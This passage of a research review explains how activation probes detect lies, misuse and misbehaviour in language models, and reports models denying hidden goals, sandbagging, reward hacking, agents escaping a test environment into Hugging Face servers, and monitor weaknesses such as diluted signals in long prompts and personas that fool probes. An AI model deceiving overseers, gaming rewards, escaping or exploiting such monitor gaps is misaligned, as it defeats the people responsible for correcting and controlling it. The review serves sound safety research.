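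An AUROC of 0.13 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. The lies were false claims not to have dangerous knowledge, and they may resemble the polite refusals that models learn in training.

A probe fitted to one dataset can use that dataset's shortcuts, so the last column doesn't show that a good general probe exists. The probes in that column also read the model's reply to a follow-up question, while the transferred probes averaged over the original answer.

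Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check Llama 3.3 70B's answers in Harm-Pressure Choice. The second model disagreed with the official correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. If the official answer is wrong, a model that chose a different one may have answered honestly.

### Role-play and three confounders

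In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether probes detect falsehoods that a model states in character. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as the default assistant. A person reviewed the resulting 8,916 responses. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says, even if the persona would believe it.

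In this data, every false answer follows a persona prompt, so the system prompt alone predicts the label. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. A probe that only detects the flat-earther prompt can't distinguish the two answers in this test.

They also built three datasets in which the true answer lacks something that usually goes with truth:

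- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards false answers, and several examples that follow it. The model then finds the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it.

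The study tested eight linear probes from earlier work, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was fitted to | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
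| Characters with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

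On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. All but one scored below 0.5 on compliance, and that one was exactly backwards on persona belief. Models normally learn to be truthful and to follow instructions at the same time, so a probe for one can easily detect the other instead.

Von Klinski and colleagues fitted the new probe to simple facts and to questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. They inserted both the correct and the false answer and labelled each accordingly. On the questions with this instruction, the false answer is the compliant one, and the models gave it over 99% of the probability. Compared with the probe in the first row, the closest match because it is also a logistic regression on the token that ends the model's turn, the new training data raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the same-prompt score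 from 0.885 to 0.976. The new data also included facts about chemical elements.

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data around these confounders. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas and the probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

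### Lies that nobody asked for

A probe can also score well overall but fail on the lies that matter most. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) gave models a role and some embarrassing information, then had a user ask about it. Most of the deceptive answers came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, and the rest were spontaneous.

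| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Deceptive answers in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous ones among them | 271 | 122 |
| Spontaneous ones flagged | 9% | 2% |

Spontaneous lies make up only 4% of the 70B model's deceptive answers. A detector that perfectly separated the instructed lies from truthful answers but guessed on the spontaneous ones would still have an overall AUROC of 0.98. The chance that a lie scored higher than a truthful answer to the same question was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones.

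Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because many of the missed lies are subtle. In one example, a religious leader asks a logistics system about the safety of donation shipments. The "deceptive" answer discloses that explosives passed through undetected. It uses almost the same words as the truthful answer, and the detector's scores for the two differ by less than 0.01. A person might not call that answer a lie either. The result is still a reason for caution in using instructed lies to estimate how well a probe will work in practice.

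Some probes detect spontaneous lies well; Luikham's had a balanced accuracy of 0.93. Luikham also tested transfer between spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. A probe fitted to spontaneous lies reached 0.98 on instructed ones, and the best probe fitted to instructed lies reached 0.89 on spontaneous ones. When the task was to name the type of deception, a probe fitted to instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Luikham's prompts gave the model an incentive to deceive, which may have produced more blatant lies than those in the other study.

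### The same denial from two models

The FIBS study (for "Falsehoods in Broad Settings") collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, rather than building a small, carefully balanced training set. The families include pressured chats, deception games and false reports about tool use. In about three-quarters of the transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Both the original answer and the reply may be true or false. Either "Yes" or "No" can therefore be a lie, so the word alone doesn't reveal the label.

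Almost all the training labels follow from the text or from well-known facts. The hardest test required the probes to detect a model's lies about itself. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the best probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It detected 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

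This "axial" probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, so its success isn't evidence that a linear probe would do equally well. The study also compared it with an average of linear probes at several layers on two other kinds of lie that the text alone doesn't reveal. The linear probes were consistently worse at detecting whether a hint had pushed a model away from the multiple-choice answer it believed. On false answers to politically sensitive questions about China, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

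A few months earlier, Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about whether probes can detect denials of a hidden goal. They trained 13 models that admitted a hidden behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their answers. For instance, one translated sentences as if the user were female, but denied knowing the user's gender. A probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these models. The corresponding figures for the "Did you lie?" probe were 0.81 and 0.65.

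The two studies' results differ partly because of the choice of measure. Both earlier probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the cut-off for calling an answer a lie did not work on those models. A chain-of-thought judge, which reads the model's reasoning, did best with 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favoured the judge.

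The FIBS probes did not work on every model organism. Their AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight tested, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this last model doesn't believe it has the goal when asked. When the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but attributing a missed lie to a missing belief brings back the circularity unless researchers have evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the probe.

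### One deception direction or several

Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes to Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions to be honest or dishonest, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. They then tested the probes on ten deception datasets. Probes fitted with the usual instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and those fitted with the best single alternative averaged 0.721.

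Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gain was largest on questions that pressure the model to contradict what it has learned. On these, a probe fitted to an instruction about lying under pressure scored 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the usual probe. These gains are optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing their test scores. The researchers conclude that organisations should choose a probe for the kind of deception that concerns them instead of looking for a universal one.

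Luikham's measurements suggest that the representations of different kinds of deception overlap. The directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. By the same calculation as for Tsatsos's reused probes, using one direction to detect the other kind of lie roughly halves the separation between lies and honest answers, which would lower an AUROC of 0.98 to about 0.85. This may also explain why probes for spontaneous lies detected instructed lies better than probes for instructed lies detected spontaneous ones. Instructed lies were so far from honest answers that half the separation was still enough to detect them.

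A single probe can still be useful when different kinds of lies have different directions. A probe halfway between two directions at 60 degrees is 30 degrees from each and keeps 87% of the separation for both. In the same example, its AUROC would be about 0.96 on each kind of lie. Finding such a probe requires training data that includes both kinds. No single probe works if two datasets require opposite signs, which can happen when a probe has learned compliance instead of truth.

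### Does a model have beliefs to contradict?

Some researchers object that what these probes are meant to detect may be ill-defined. People mostly keep their beliefs when they change the subject or talk to someone new, but a language model can answer consistently as a climate scientist in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in the next. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a role-play prompt may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

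Von Klinski and colleagues deal with this by choosing the default assistant as the standard, on the practical grounds that a false answer can harm a user whatever produced it. This makes the test well defined, but a probe that correctly tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail it.

One of the FIBS model organisms steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users, its training kept it close to the original model. The axial probe detected the false denials with an AUROC of 0.997 on the enterprise tier, but flagged only 2% of the same denials on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may believe it has no goal of promoting Bird Labs. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user could therefore get a reassuring probe score, even though the same model would mislead enterprise customers.

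Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak hope for lie detectors. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach, is to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. The weak hope is that a detector helps an audit by responding to something that correlates with lying, which doesn't require a theory of belief.

*AgentDecept* (2026) clearly illustrates the weak hope. Its probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so they had no access to what Gemini believed. The linear probe for falsified reports still had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifications at a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a cut-off that flagged 1%.

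### Training data, linearity or the target

Training data appears to be the largest source of failure. On nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten datasets, a linear probe trained on part of the dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. The probes may have relied on shortcuts, but their scores show that a linear classifier was flexible enough to distinguish the classes in those datasets. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed most failures on role-play by changing the training examples while keeping the probe linear. In the FIBS study, detection of AI agents' sabotage was still improving when the training set reached 153,000 transcripts.

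More flexible probes don't help much when the data is narrow. Moustafa and colleagues tried a classifier that also takes products of pairs of activations as inputs. Its average AUROC on Liars' Bench was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

Whether a probe is linear matters more when the data is broad, although this effect is hard to separate from the effect of how much of the network the probe reads. When Kimi K3 acted as an agent with a secret side task, an average of linear probes at several layers detected its sabotage with an AUROC of 0.89. Small non-linear networks reading the same vectors reached 0.94, and the axial probe, which also reads more tokens, reached 0.98. On the other large models, the linear probes were within 0.05 of the best probe's AUROC.

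The FIBS study's simplest baseline is also a linear readout. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", it compares the model's own probabilities for "No" and "Yes". As with "queen" and "king", the log of their ratio is a weighted sum of the last activation vector. The weights come from the output head and were not fitted to examples of lying. Across the eight model organisms, this readout had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. In these models, asking the question evidently brought much of the relevant information into linear form by the last layer. The readout might fail on a model trained specifically to keep those probabilities from revealing its deception.

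Better data or a more flexible probe can't settle disputes over how to label a statement. For example, someone has to decide whether the Bird Labs model's free-tier denials are lies before anyone can train a probe to flag them.

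## Probes in deployed monitoring and model audits

The best-documented probes in commercial use are designed to detect things that are easier to define than lies, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main advantage is that they add almost nothing to a company's computing costs, because the monitored model computes the activation vectors anyway. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double those costs if the second model is as capable as the one it monitors.

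### Short training prompts and long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The simplest design was a linear probe on a middle layer, which scores each of the n tokens and averages the scores:

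score = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·h_n)/n + b

The researchers trained this probe without long prompts, because the activation vectors of a million tokens take up too much memory for an ordinary training loop. To make long test prompts, they combined a request with the contents of several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

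Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 8, every other token scores −2, and a positive average triggers an alarm. The average is 3 in a 200-token prompt but −1.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as it would be without the attack.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average would give 8 in both cases, but it causes false alarms. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design is a compromise. It averages the scores within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. One stray token with a score of 8 among nine with −2 gives only −1, while an attack of ten tokens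 or more still gives 8. (The real probe also learns how much weight each token gets within its window.)

The main results, in per cent, include these:

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 8.63 |
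| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |

The weighted error also covers other test sets, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

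The second row uses a rule that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2025. The probe is trained as usual, but it then keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and outputs the highest value this average reaches. This change reduced misses on long attacks from 99% to under 2%, so a linear readout could detect the attacks, but the plain average had diluted the signal. With the new rule, the probe also falsely flagged one in seven ordinary long prompts.

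The attention probes aren't linear, because they pass each activation vector through a small MLP first. But the probes in the third and fourth rows both use this MLP and differ mainly in their pooling rule, which is how they combine tokens, so the drop in misses from 88% to 3% comes largely from that rule. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced rules that take a maximum over tokens. The best designs did not differ significantly from one another. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the language model Flash had a lower weighted error (2.04%) than one of their probes (2.50%), although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models they tested. Their preferred probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Flash.

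### Asking a language model only when the probe is unsure

A cascade combines a probe with a language model by giving the probe two cut-offs. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is below the lower cut-off, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. This can make fewer mistakes than either detector alone because a probe with a single cut-off makes most of its mistakes near it, and the language model often makes different ones.

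When Kramár and colleagues' cascade sent 8% of requests to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. These two figures probably describe different settings, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and a check by Flash costs a tenth of a cent:

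- Sending everything to Flash costs $1,000.
- The probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper, so running it on everything costs at most 10 cents.
- Running the probe and sending 8% of requests to Flash costs about $80, or a twelfth of the full price.
- A fiftieth of the full price is $20, which pays for checks on only 2% of requests, or on a larger share if they are shorter than average.

The error bars overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the cascade worse, presumably because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

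Other groups have reported similar savings. Kramár and colleagues write that the cascade built by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues kept most of the language model's performance and used little more compute than the probe alone. Anthropic's 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses probes that read every layer of the model instead of one. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used probes as a first filter for high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The sliding window in the Gemini probe is adapted from their method.

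### Why false alarms decide whether a probe is useful

A false-positive rate of 0.7% sounds low, but almost all traffic is harmless. If a share p of requests are attacks, and a probe flags a share d of attacks and a share f of harmless requests, then the share of its alarms that are real is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

For the preferred Gemini probe on short prompts, d is 0.914 and f is 0.007. Nobody outside Google knows p, so the table tries three values for a million requests:

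| Attacks among a million requests | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,142 | 6,930 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 914 | 6,993 | 12% |
| 100 | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |

With 100 attacks in a million requests, catching all of them would raise the share of the probe's alarms that are correct to only 1.4%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 12%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The best detector of false denials of a hidden goal caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%. If one denial in 1,000 were a lie, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

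False alarms also affect some users far more than others. The Gemini probe flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts, and Flash flagged 14%. Many of the people who ask such questions defend computer systems for a living. Kramár and colleagues accepted the higher rate, giving these errors a twenty-fifth of the weight of false alarms on ordinary traffic.

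A company can tolerate many false alarms if an alarm only triggers a second check. Suppose a language model as accurate as Flash reviews all the alarms in the last row of the table. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 21 false alarms and 84 real attacks remain flagged. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the language model may also misclassify ambiguous requests that the probe gets wrong.

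### Watching the model instead of the user

*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* calls activation probes a practical, deployed part of safety systems, but notes that the two systems it discusses deal only with misuse by people. OpenAI has since added probes to a system for detecting misbehaviour by its own models. OpenAI described this system in October 2026, three months after some of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

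According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes form the first of four layers. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, and a language model reviews what they flag. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an AI investigator examines it. OpenAI sends traffic from its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and from its staff's use of the coding agent Codex, straight to the reviewer.

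OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026). If the reviewer found five problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 100 in all. The method works poorly for very rare problems. If the probes missed only ten, there is a 60% chance that the sample would include none of them.

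When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new system running, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape. The real break-in came more than 30 hours later. In September, the system caught a real escape from a training environment within 15 minutes. These results are weak evidence about the probes themselves, because they concern the whole system and the September case came from a training run, where the system may not have used the probes.

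Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes probes for a more common problem, reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it satisfies the measure it is scored on without doing the intended task, for example by copying a known solution. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models, checked runs of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

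Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activation vectors on simple, artificial code examples. It then searched ordinary web text for passages that activate this direction strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These passages are good evidence that the direction responds to more than a quirk of the code examples, but showing that the models use the direction when they cheat would require an intervention.

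Goodfire reports that its probes also catch cases that language models miss when they read the written reasoning. The base rate is much higher here than in misuse detection, so a larger share of alarms are correct. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, then 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 1,000 did, that share would fall to 8%. A probe that works well on benchmarks where reward hacking is common may therefore be of little use for monitoring a model that rarely does it.

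Companies that run open-weight models can also fit their own monitors. The forum post *Rogue AI Agents: Is Surface-Level Monitoring Enough?* describes probes that read a model's activations just before it uses a tool. The probes predicted whether the tool was needed with 71% to 75% accuracy, and how risky its use was with 89% to 90% accuracy. Linear probes did better than probes on sparse autoencoder features, as they did in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. The post notes that the probes may partly pick up evidence already in the text, in which case a text classifier that needs little compute might do as well.

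### Reading activations in an audit

An audit before release has more time per conversation than a live monitor, but the auditors often don't know what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a chosen property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no such labels, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It works as follows:

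1. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector in place of a token's usual vector and writes a short description of it.
2. A second copy, cut off at the layer the vector came from, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The rebuilt vectors capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, up from 30% to 40% before the main training.

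The method helped explain a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to examine the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. The faulty data exists whether or not the descriptions were accurate, so finding it is strong evidence that the method is useful.

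The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions included phrases about a constructed scenario. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions showed such suspicion more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model almost never expressed it in writing. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act after release.

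Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the signs of suspicion vary as expected. The signs appeared more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote an evaluation to be more realistic. However, the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. If a vector contains enough detail about an artificial-looking scenario, the verbalizer might recognise a test even if the audited model had not, which would produce the same two results.

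The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring tokens, and that the general theme was usually right. They also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, then steered the model using the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two descriptions. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description captured at least part of what the model was using.

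In a separate test, AI agents investigated why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents using the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem. Other forms of access to a model's internals may not always improve an audit. The forum post on monitoring describes work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Deception probes did well at first, while a monitor without access to activations got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and model organisms, the probes also got worse.

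### AISI's current view

AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight of AI may change. In December, its *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This gives developers more reason to want monitors that don't depend on what a model writes.

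If monitoring text became less effective, good probes would be more valuable, but that wouldn't show that probes are good enough to replace it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Labels, outside checks and failures

Real traffic doesn't come with true labels. In the Gemini study, experts labelled the short attacks, while samples of ordinary traffic counted as harmless. If one in 1,000 of those ordinary prompts were an attack, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as high as that of the best probe in the study. Even with perfect labels and no false alarms, it takes about 30,000 harmless prompts to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%. The company may have to repeat the measurement after each model update, since a probe's false-positive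 rate can rise even if its AUROC stays the same.

Good results on a fixed test set also don't assure that a probe will stay accurate when someone deliberately tries to defeat it.

Outside researchers usually can't repeat these studies because they have no access to the activations of closed models. Kramár and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing their methods on open models and public data. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examine its monitoring system from the inside. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the groups found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production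 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Companies also have little incentive to publish the cases their probes missed. OpenAI acknowledged that its misbehaviour monitors were switched off in the tests where the Hugging Face incident began, but that was a gap in coverage, not a probe error. To judge the probes, outsiders would need to know how many serious problems the reviewer finds in the random 5% sample and how many of those a person confirms.
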